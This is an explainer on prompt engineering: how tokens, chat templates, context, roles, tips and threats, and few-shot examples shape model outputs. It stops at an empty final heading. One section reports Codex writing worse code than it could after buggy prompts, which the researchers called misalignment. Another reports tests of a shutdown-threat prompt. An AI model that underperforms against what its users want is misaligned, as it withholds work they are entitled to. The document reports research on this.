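# Prompt engineering for language and image models: how prompts steer outputs, and how prompting differs from instructing a person

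## What a prompt is and how a model uses it

Prompt engineering means writing the text that a generative model receives so that it produces the desired output. The text can include instructions, examples, documents or an earlier conversation. Unlike other ways of adapting a model, prompt engineering leaves the model unchanged. *A comprehensive taxonomy of prompt engineering techniques for large language models* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines it as guiding output "without altering model parameters". Parameters, or weights, are the numbers, often many billions, that a developer sets by training the model and that determine how it responds to any input.

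A prompt, in the broad sense, is everything a model receives before it produces its output. In everyday usage, the word means just the text a person types. In a chat application, that text is usually only part of the full prompt, because the application adds the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps some files. Image generators also take prompts, but a separate component first turns the words into vectors.

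Most prompts are written in ordinary language, so writing one looks a lot like briefing a colleague, and in some ways the two are alike. But a language model does one narrow thing with a prompt, and understanding that step makes the oddities of prompting easier to follow.

### Tokens and the next-token distribution

Language models process and produce text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The researchers built the vocabulary with byte pair encoding, which starts from small units (here the 256 possible values of a byte) and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. Frequent words become single tokens, while rare words are split into several. Without restrictions, the procedure created tokens for many versions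 of words like "dog" with different punctuation attached, so the researchers blocked most merges between different kinds of character, such as letters and punctuation.

These details matter to prompt writers because the model receives only the resulting list of token numbers. An extra space or a capital letter can change that list even when a human reader sees the same sentence. Researchers use the term prompt sensitivity, or brittleness, when a change that preserves a prompt's meaning alters a model's outputs or scores. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the limitations that have persisted through every generation of OpenAI's models covered in the review.

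From the list of tokens the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the next-token distribution. Software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again. For a prompt x and an output y made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole output is

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The probability of a whole output, given the prompt, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and all the output tokens before it. The prompt appears in every factor, so it affects the last word of a long answer as well as the first. The model's earlier tokens also affect later ones, so an early mistake can carry through the rest.

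Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 a few sample questions with answers, followed by "Who wrote the book the origin of species?" GPT-2 assigned the answer "Charles Darwin" a probability of 83.4%. If each name is a single token, that figure is the probability of "Charles" after the question, multiplied by the probability of "Darwin" after the question and "Charles". GPT-2 also answered "California", with a probability of 59.2%, when asked for the largest US state by land mass, although the right answer is Alaska. These probabilities measure how likely a text is to follow the prompt, so the model gives a true answer only when training has made that answer the likely one.

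A model can pick a token in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, often from a shortlist (top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens), so the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. A prompt changes the probabilities but does not guarantee a particular output. For example, OpenAI (2025) explains that developers using gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models, can describe a required output format in the prompt. The description will influence the model, but guaranteeing the format takes separate software that enforces it during sampling.

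### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text. It helps to think of its prompt as the opening of a text that the model continues, and a request is not always a good opening for its own answer. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, examined the prompt "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. The most common failure was a second sentence in French, which is a reasonable prediction because many French passages run to more than one sentence.

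Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to answer requests, typically on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of the model's outputs. Afridi and colleagues trace the change to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback, and to the chat models that followed. Users could then say what they wanted instead of having to show the model a pattern to complete.

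Reasoning models are trained differently, so that they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer without being asked. In the gpt-oss models, a line near the start of the prompt controls how much of this reasoning they write by setting the level to low, medium or high.

### How a conversation becomes one sequence

Even after this extra training, chat models continue a sequence of tokens, just as base models do, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library. A conversation therefore has to be turned into such a sequence first. A chat template does this by joining the messages in order and adding control tokens, which mark where each message begins or ends and who is speaking.

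The guide gives an example with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. The developer's standing instructions, which are placed before the user's messages and called the system prompt, are to answer in the style of a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template writes a marker for the system role, the pirate instruction and an end token, then a marker for the user, the question and another end token. It ends with a marker for the assistant. The model continues from there with a reply that begins with "Matey" and gives the number as none. If a developer leaves out the final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

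A developer can also write the first words of the reply and let the model continue from them, which is called prefilling. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the user asks a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant". The developer starts the reply with "The answer is (" and limits the model to one more token, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produces "C". Instructing a person has no close equivalent, because a person would know that someone else had written the opening words.

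Templates differ between models, even closely related ones. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct come from the same base model, but Zephyr's template labels each speaker, while Mistral's puts each user message between a pair of markers. Hugging Face warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Using a prompt written or optimized for one model on another is called prompt transfer, and a mismatched template is one of the simplest ways it can fail.

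The documentation for gpt-oss follows one short prompt, "What is 2 + 2?", through a reasoning model. The template puts a start marker and the word "user" before the question and an end marker after it, then adds a start marker and the word "assistant". The model's output begins with the label "analysis", which separates the working from the answer. The next 18 tokens are the working, which restates the question and notes that it is simple arithmetic. After an end marker, the model opens a second message labeled "final" and writes "2 + 2 = 4." in eight tokens (17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13), where 17 is the digit 2, 19 is the digit 4 and 220 is a space. A last token, 200002, signals the software to stop. The model generates the labels and markers in its output as it does the digits, by predicting the next token. OpenAI advises developers to show users only the final message.

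### What a prompt leaves behind

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so however well the model does with one, the next user gets the same model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, specified every task purely as text, with no further training.

A model retains nothing from a text once it has left the context, the sequence of tokens the model is given. Anthropic describes its standard interface as stateless, meaning the developer's program sends the full conversation again with every request. The developer can make up the earlier replies in that conversation, so they need not come from Claude. A newer option, still in beta in late 2026, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation between requests and deletes it at most an hour after its last use. This saves sending the text again but does not add it to the model's weights.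 When a chat product appears to remember a user from last week, it is usually because software has stored some text and put it back into the prompt. A model therefore needs the whole briefing every time, whereas a colleague who has done a job once will normally remember something of it.

Even within one conversation, later prompts can leave out some earlier text. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers to remove the model's earlier reasoning once it has given a final answer. If the user follows up with "What about 9 / 2?", the model receives the first question and its answer, but not the steps between them.

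### From "TL;DR:" to chat

Before prompting, the usual way to apply a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of that task, typically thousands or more. Radford and colleagues tested how well GPT-2 performed without fine-tuning. To get summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, they added "TL;DR:" after each article, an abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" that often introduces a summary on the internet. The model then generated 100 tokens, sampling each from the two most probable, and they kept the first three sentences.

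The hint clearly changed the output, raising the average score from 15.03 to 21.40 on ROUGE, a family of measures of the overlap between a summary and a reference written by people. The summaries were still poor. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and GPT-2 often confused details such as how many cars were in a crash. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a few characters can trigger a kind of behaviour than that GPT-2 could summarise well.

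GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues used it to establish few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples in the prompt, as a general method. Reynolds and McDonell note that users of OpenAI's interface and of the text game AI Dungeon then shared successful techniques mostly on blogs and social media. In 2021 the two collected such techniques under the name "prompt programming" and treated the prompt as a program in natural language. Sahoo, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* that a prompt can also consist of learned vectors instead of natural language. Such a soft prompt is a prefix of numbers that are adjusted during training and don't correspond to words.

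OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and it reportedly passed 100 million users within a few months (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, *Language Models*, 2023). Its users saw a prompt as a message to an assistant, and the template was hidden from them.

### The prompt of an agent

By 2026, software supplies much of the text in prompts. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools such as a web search or a command line. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that each turn of the company's coding agent starts when the agent adds the user's input to the prompt it prepares for the model. According to InfoQ (2026), the first prompt contains general rules such as coding standards, the tools the agent can call, and an input section of text, images and files. The input section includes information about the local environment and AGENTS.md, a file of instructions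 for agents. The user's request may be a small fraction of the prompt.

The prompt grows as the model works. In an example for gpt-oss, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the prompt already describes a weather function. The model writes one line of reasoning, then a call to the function with the city's name. The software runs the function and appends the result, sunny and 20 degrees. The model then receives the entire sequence, including its earlier reasoning, and continues from there.

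The maximum context length has grown from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 to about a million in recent models, according to Afridi and colleagues. Selecting what to include is still necessary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall information less accurately as the context fills up. It attributes this partly to the number of interactions between tokens, since n tokens form n² pairs and the model has a limited capacity to track them.

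Context engineering is the practice of choosing and maintaining the tokens a model receives at each step. Anthropic uses "prompt engineering" to mean writing instructions and regards context engineering as its successor. If a prompt is everything the model receives, the two are the same activity, but software now does much of it repeatedly during a task, whereas a person used to do it once at the start.

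One technique is compaction, in which the software has the model summarize a conversation that is nearing the context limit, then starts a new context with the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also includes the five files it opened most recently. An agent can also keep notes in a file outside the context and read them back later. Or it can hand a search to a second agent, which may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. In each case a model writes part of a later prompt, and that prompt lacks whatever the model left out. Anthropic cautions that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

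## Wording as a clue to what kind of text comes next

A model trained on internet text can better predict how a text continues if it considers where the text comes from. A sentence full of medical terms could open a journal article or a worried person's forum post, and the two continue differently. One account of prompting therefore treats the prompt as evidence about what kind of author or document would have produced it. This account helps explain several odd results, especially with base models, but it is less reliable for predicting the effects of tricks people try on chatbots, such as calling the model an expert or offering it a tip.

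### The prompt as evidence

Write x for the prompt, y for a possible continuation and s for a possible source. The probability of the continuation is then

p(y | x) = ∑ₛ p(s | x) p(y | x, s)

For each source, the formula multiplies the probability that this source produced the prompt by the probability that it would continue with y, and then adds up the results. Bayes' rule supplies the first factor:

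p(s | x) = p(x | s) p(s) / ∑ₛ′ p(x | s′) p(s′)

A word in the prompt therefore changes the sources' weights only when some sources use it more often than others. GPT-3 tends to follow a French sentence with more French, even when the user wanted a translation. This is consistent with the explanation above, because a French sentence is more often part of a French passage than of a translation exercise.

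Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied a version of this idea to prompts that contain examples. In place of sources, they use latent concepts, which are hidden properties of a whole document that shape its wording, such as its being a short biography. In their illustration, GPT-3 is given statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was", and it assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Biographies often move from a name to a nationality, so a model that has inferred the biography concept can supply the next nationality. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the right concept outweighs the others as examples accumulate. On average, each example multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by a number below one, so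 that relative weight shrinks exponentially.

The formula is a general rule of probability, and applying it to language models requires several assumptions. Xie and colleagues assume that each training document follows one concept, which governs a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. They also assume that the language model has learned the resulting distribution exactly, and that the concept behind the prompt occurs in the training text. Finally, the examples must distinguish that concept from the alternatives strongly enough to outweigh the prompt's unusual transitions, since biographies do not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Internet text and real models meet these conditions only loosely, although later theorists have relaxed some of them, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*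 (2023).

As a check, Xie and colleagues generated artificial text that matched their description and trained small models on it. Two kinds of neural network learned to use the examples in a prompt, and this depended crucially on the latent concepts in the training text. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much of GPT-3's behaviour it explains.

One can also use this account to explain almost any effect of wording after the fact. The phrase "think step by step", style words in image prompts and even a Star Trek theme that helped a model with arithmetic could all be described as clues to a kind of source. Cases where the account predicts an effect in advance are therefore more useful.

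### A worked example: the careless programmer

Suppose that careful and careless programmers are equally likely to have written a piece of code. The prompt is a short function, which contains a bug with probability 0.1 if the programmer is careful and 0.6 if the programmer is careless. The next line contains a bug with probability 0.05 or 0.3. Before seeing the function, the chance of a bug in the next line is

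0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.175

Now suppose that the function does contain a bug. Careless programmers write such functions six times as often as careful ones, so the odds are six to one that this programmer is careless, a probability of about 0.857. The chance of a bug in the next line becomes

0.143 × 0.05 + 0.857 × 0.3 ≈ 0.264

If the function had contained no bugs, the same calculation would give about 0.127. For simplicity, the example assumes that the first bug affects the next line only through what it reveals about the programmer.

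The example also suggests why asking for better code may not be enough. Suppose the prompt includes a comment saying that the code must be correct. If careless programmers write such comments as often as careful ones do, the comment doesn't change the odds. If careful programmers write them twice as often, the odds of carelessness fall from 6:1 to 3:1, and the chance of another bug falls to about 0.238. That is still well above the original 0.175, because the bug is stronger evidence of carelessness than the comment is of care.

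### Does buggy code lead to more buggy code?

The prediction held for Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that when the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of. The effect persisted even when the prompt told the model to write correct code. They described this as misalignment, since the model could do what the user wanted but did something else.

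The gap between clean and buggy prompts grew with model size, though McKenzie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that larger models still produced more correct code overall. As in the worked example, their explanation for the gap is that buggy code probably tends to precede more buggy code in the training text, so a model that predicts the text well will reproduce the pattern.

Other experiments with flawed code are harder to interpret. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a far larger drop. Four models completed partial programs correctly 41.1% to 54.9% of the time when the given code was sound, but only 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. However, these models had to build on the flawed code, which may simply be harder. The paper suggests that they sometimes ignored the small change that created the potential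 bug, and sometimes reacted to it but could not work around it.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took real Java programs with known bugs and cut each one off just before the faulty line, so the prompt did not contain the bug. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% for normal code. Across seven models, 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o the figure was 82.61%. Memorization is a likely explanation, since public code repositories often preserve the buggy version alongside the fix. In such cases, the prompt may identify a source as narrow as a single file.

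The closest recent test of the Codex result concerns security. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write a new web application in a project that already held other finished applications, which the agents did not need for the task. The researchers prepared secure and insecure versions of the existing code, left everything else the same, and attacked the new applications to test their security. The 96 tasks combined 24 kinds of application with four programming frameworks. Insecure neighbouring code reduced the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4%, compared with having no neighbouring code.

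The effect was much larger in a second experiment with five widely used C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw and asked the agent to fill the gap. The two tasks in each of the 20 pairs differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. Agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure, with an average gap of 35.4%. The models tested included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Telling agents to follow the existing style strengthened the effect. Warning them about security weakened the effect but did not eliminate it, just as the comment in the worked example lowers the chance of a bug but does not return it to its original level.

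The Codex effect, or something like it, has persisted through five years of progress, but its cause may have changed. If agents were inferring a careless author, almost any serious flaw nearby should make their own code worse. But when Sun and colleagues surrounded the task with flaws that could not occur in the new application, security changed little. This suggests that agents copy a nearby solution to a similar problem, including its flaw. When asked why they had written the vulnerable code, agents attributed it to another place in the project in 76.5% of cases, and when asked to review the same code for bugs, they found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A model's account of its own output is weak evidence about causes, but here it fits the controlled comparison. In the formula, copying belongs to p(y | x, s), the way a given source continues this prompt, and can happen without any change in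 the probabilities the model assigns to possible sources.

Not every test finds an effect. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, used 200 vulnerable functions that also had patched versions. Models that saw the patched code reproduced vulnerabilities at least as often as models that saw the vulnerable code. The results may differ partly because these functions were a random sample covering 75 types of flaw, whereas Sun and colleagues chose neighbouring code that resembled the task.

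### Role play

The source a prompt implies can also be a character. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, proposes that a chatbot is best described as playing a part. The prompt sets up a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model generates what that character would plausibly say next. Early in a conversation, many slightly different characters fit the text, so the paper describes the model as maintaining a range of them at once.

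In a game of twenty questions, a person who agrees to think of an object normally picks one and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not have picked one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the answers so far. Each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next one, which narrows the range of objects and characters that still fit.

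Describing a chatbot's behaviour as role play gives a reason to be cautious about what chatbots say about themselves. When a chatbot writes that it is frightened or wants money, it may be writing what a character in its position would say. The sentence does not establish that the model has a fear or desire that a prompt could exploit. The role-play description does not, however, supply probabilities that anyone could check.

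### Ciphers and likely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks to see how far the models favour text that is common in general, even when the prompt leaves no doubt about the right answer. "Autoregression" here means predicting the next word from the previous ones, and the "embers" are the traces this training leaves in a model's behaviour on other tasks.

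The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" The most common version online is rot-13, a shift of 13, which people use to hide spoilers in forums. The researchers told the models which shift to use and gave them an example.

When the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, GPT-4 decoded rot-13 correctly 51% of the time. When it was a jumble of words, accuracy fell to 13%, although the procedure is the same for every letter. To see why this might happen, treat decoding as a search for the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

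P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message matches a given cipher text, so the first factor alone should determine the answer. But if a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several messages will keep some probability, and the second factor will favor the more ordinary one. McCoy and colleagues use the equation to predict what kind of mistakes a language model will make, without claiming that the model calculates these two factors.

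They tested that prediction by changing one word of an ordinary sentence to an unlikely word with similar spelling. One message asked whether people were building "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". In another message, about a plan to collaborate with otters, it decoded "otters" as "others". Both models produced the more natural sentence more often than the correct one.

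How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of one and 76% on a shift of three, the cipher associated with Julius Caesar, but only 2% on a shift of two. On every shift other than one, three and 13 it scored below 3%. Those three are also the most common in a large sample of web text. The match is imperfect, since rot-13 is by far the most common of them and GPT-4 did better on the other two. Other tasks gave similar contrasts for GPT-4:

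| Task | Common or likely case | Accuracy | Rare or unlikely case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a reversed list of words in order | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Jumbled words | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Jumbled words | 2% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Join one letter from each word | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
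| Calculate a linear function | (9/5)x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |

Some of the errors show the prompt's wording affecting the answer directly. One message, encoded with a shift of two, said that a decision was influenced by the political climate of the time. GPT-4 decoded it as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." Words such as "decryption" are generally less common than "decision", but the instructions were about ciphers and seem to have made related words more likely throughout the answer. A person would normally keep the instructions separate from the message to be decoded.

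McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better, and the gap between common and rare tasks almost closed. For example, it scored 100% on joining first letters and 99.9% on joining second letters. A gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort a list in which every word began with "i". o1 also still did clearly better when the answer was more likely. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to write more reasoning for the unlikely ones.

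Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 or o1, so these scores are weak evidence of what models can do today. McCoy and colleagues argued that when a model makes mistakes, it should make more of them on rare tasks and unlikely answers. They did not argue that the tasks were impossible for language models.

### What instruction tuning changes

McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning out of their 2023 analysis because next-word prediction takes up much more of training. But instruction tuning matters a good deal to someone writing a prompt. Next-word prediction gives the model probabilities based on existing text, and instruction tuning then shifts those probabilities towards answers the developer prefers, including answers that would have been unlikely on any web page.

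The assistant marker in the chat template also helps establish who is writing, and tuning has taught the model how the assistant usually writes. A misspelled question would make a base model more likely to produce misspelled text. For a chat model, it should mainly be a clue about the user, and the reply can still be spelled correctly. This separation is incomplete, since the agents in the experiments by Sun and colleagues had been through this tuning and still picked up flaws from the surrounding code.

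To a base model, "You are a physicist" is a clue about the text that follows. To an instruction-tuned model, it is also an instruction to act like a physicist, which the model may follow even when that makes the answer worse. According to Search Engine Journal, a University of Southern California study of role prompts found that the models best optimized to follow instructions responded most strongly to roles, gaining the most in tone and safety but losing the most in factual accuracy.

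### Expert and novice roles

If experts write more accurately than other people, telling a model that it is an expert should make its answers more accurate. Guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended assigning roles. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this advice in *Playing Pretend*, the fourth Prompting Science Report from the Wharton School.

Researchers tested six models on multiple-choice questions: 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry from GPQA Diamond, and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. They used 12 versions of the prompt. One had no role, eight described a world-class expert in a particular field, and three described someone with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child, or a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". Each model answered every question 25 times with each version.

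No expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even when the role matched the subject. Models given the role of a physics expert, for example, did no better on physics questions than models given no role. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose gains included 8.9 percentage points in the role of an engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such benefit.

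Roles with little knowledge reduced accuracy more. On GPQA Diamond, all three of these roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role lowered GPT-4o's. The one exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 9.8 points higher in the role of a young child. Basil and colleagues regard this as a quirk of that model.

The source account is consistent with a toddler role making answers worse while an expert role does not improve them. A PhD-level exam question already suggests that a knowledgeable answer will follow, and tuning has pushed the assistant towards correct answers. The word "expert" therefore adds little, while "toddler" suggests a different kind of answer. A prompt also cannot supply facts that the model never learned. The test may have understated the value of an expert role, because the standing instructions in every condition, including the one without a role, already described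 the model as "a very intelligent assistant".

Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes followed its role too literally. When the prompt told it that it was an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 trials per question, usually saying that it lacked the relevant knowledge. The model still had its knowledge of physics, but it replied as an economist might to a physics question.

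People want more from a role than accuracy on exam questions. The University of Southern California study found roles useful for tone, formatting and readability, but advised against them for checking facts and for tasks that depend heavily on logic. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) similarly reports that a role can make code slightly less correct but improve its quality by reducing "code smells", which are signs of poor design that do not necessarily stop a program from working. Both findings make sense if a role mostly affects how an answer is written. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers on the Wharton report, told Knowledge at Wharton that people had expected roles to help when language models first appeared, "but it matters less today."

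### Politeness, tips and threats

The idea that wording signals what kind of text comes next supports the use of expert roles better than it supports tips and threats. Arguably, text about high stakes precedes better work because people take more care when the stakes are high. But threats also appear in thrillers and angry emails, where no careful answer follows. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has nonetheless said that models "tend to do better if you threaten them".

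Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, using five models, the same 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. They compared a plain prompt with eight variations. Two offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars. Three were threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, and one said that the answer was very important to the user's career. The two longest were stories. One was an email warning that the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly every time, and the other described an expert who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment.

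On average, the eight variations made little difference. Testing them on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark. Five differences were statistically significant on GPQA Diamond, and ten on MMLU-Pro. Chance alone would produce about two in 40 at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the differences are probably real, but they did not point to a dependable technique. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored four points higher on GPQA Diamond when the prompt said the question was important to someone's career. The cancer story raised the same model's score on the engineering questions by nearly ten points, but produced no comparable gain in the other models.

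Two Gemini models did noticeably worse on the engineering questions with the shutdown email. They often replied to the email instead of answering the question in it. This makes sense if wording is a clue to what comes next. An email is usually followed by a reply, so the extra text changed the apparent task.

*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, an earlier Wharton report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), tested the effect of politeness. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered the GPQA Diamond questions 100 times each, after either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". Accuracy over the full set was about the same with either opening. On single questions, though, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by as much as 60 percentage points, sometimes in favour of the polite version and sometimes the command.

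A 60-point difference is unlikely to be noise. If a model gets a question right half the time and the trials are independent, the difference between two sets of 100 trials has a standard error of about seven points, so a 60-point gap is more than eight standard errors. The test of tips and threats also found large swings on single questions, with gains of up to 36 points and losses of up to 35, but it used only 25 trials per condition. With so few trials, the standard error is about 14 points, and across thousands of combinations of question, model and prompt, some swings of 36 points would occur by chance.

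Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit from which wording. A developer who sends the same question to a model thousands of times could test both openings enough times to compare them and keep the better one. Someone asking a new question has no such results to go on, and the averages offer little reason to promise the model a trillion dollars or to choose "please" over an order.

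## Solved examples in the prompt

In few-shot prompting, a network can pick up a task from a few solved examples without any change to its weights. To find out how, researchers have looked inside models for the mechanism and altered the examples to see which parts matter.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical prompt for judging film reviews. The first line has the input "Subpar acting." and the sentiment "Negative". The second has "Beautiful film." and "Positive". The third has the input "Amazing." and stops after the word "Sentiment:". Software then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token, and takes the more probable word as the answer. Nothing in the prompt explains the task. A prompt with two examples is called two-shot, and one with no examples is called zero-shot.

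### How a fixed network picks up a task

Solved examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, but they do affect the numbers that the network computes with them. Most language models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector, so examples early in the prompt can change the prediction.

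*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes one way this can happen. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word treated as one token, a head in an early layer copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it, so the vector for "sat" records that "cat" came just before. When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the earlier token that followed "cat" and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, so it doesn't depend on phrases from the training text.

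Exact matching would not solve the film-review prompt, because "Amazing" appears only once. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models use a looser version that matches similar items. "Amazing" could then match "Beautiful film", which would favour "Positive". They found that induction heads form early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

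Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a model can also represent the whole task compactly. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open base model with six billion parameters. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, they first ran the model on prompts with correct examples and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. Next, they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the pairs no longer showed the task. They then put the average output of one head at a time back into the model and measured how much this helped:

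effect of head = p(right answer | shuffled examples, head's average output restored) − p(right answer | shuffled examples)

A task's function vector is the sum of ten attention heads' average outputs on that task. These ten, out of 448, had the largest effect across many tasks.

When the researchers added this vector to a middle layer, GPT-J could often do the task with no examples. Its average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and English-to-French translation, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. For the much larger Llama 2 70B, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer with ten correct examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) independently reached a similar conclusion, that the model compresses the examples into a single "task vector".

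*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two mechanisms by disabling attention heads in 12 models with up to seven billion parameters. Disabling the heads that produce function vectors sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed in place. The mechanisms seem related, since many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

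Copying can still be essential when the task is to continue a pattern. According to *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance on artificial token sequences without their induction heads. The function-vector result also has not carried over to every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the vectors work in Qwen3 models, mostly at the colon just before the answer, but the same method failed on Gemma 3.

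### Random labels

Wrong answers in a prompt's examples often do little damage, which suggests that models don't learn a task from examples as a student does. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, though they used only six of these for the two largest models. Their prompts normally contained 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only zero to five points in nearly all cases, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

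When there are only two labels, about half of the random ones will be right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried examples in which every label was wrong. GPT-J lost nearly ten points in classification but still did better than with no examples.

Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The examples in the film-review prompt may therefore mainly show that the inputs are reviews and that the answer is one of two words, since the model can already tell praise from criticism. This fits the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which examples help a model infer which familiar pattern the text follows.

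The result is weaker for tasks with many possible answers. Todd and colleagues' shuffled prompts incidentally test this, because they keep the right kind of answer but pair the answers with the wrong questions. On questions that the models could answer with correct examples, GPT-J scored 39.1% with shuffled ones and Llama 2 70B scored 52.3%. Selecting the questions this way exaggerates the loss somewhat, but the loss is still far larger than five points. Shuffled examples were much better than no examples, with which GPT-J scored 5.5%. A list of countries with the wrong capitals still shows that the answer should be a capital.

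### The order of examples

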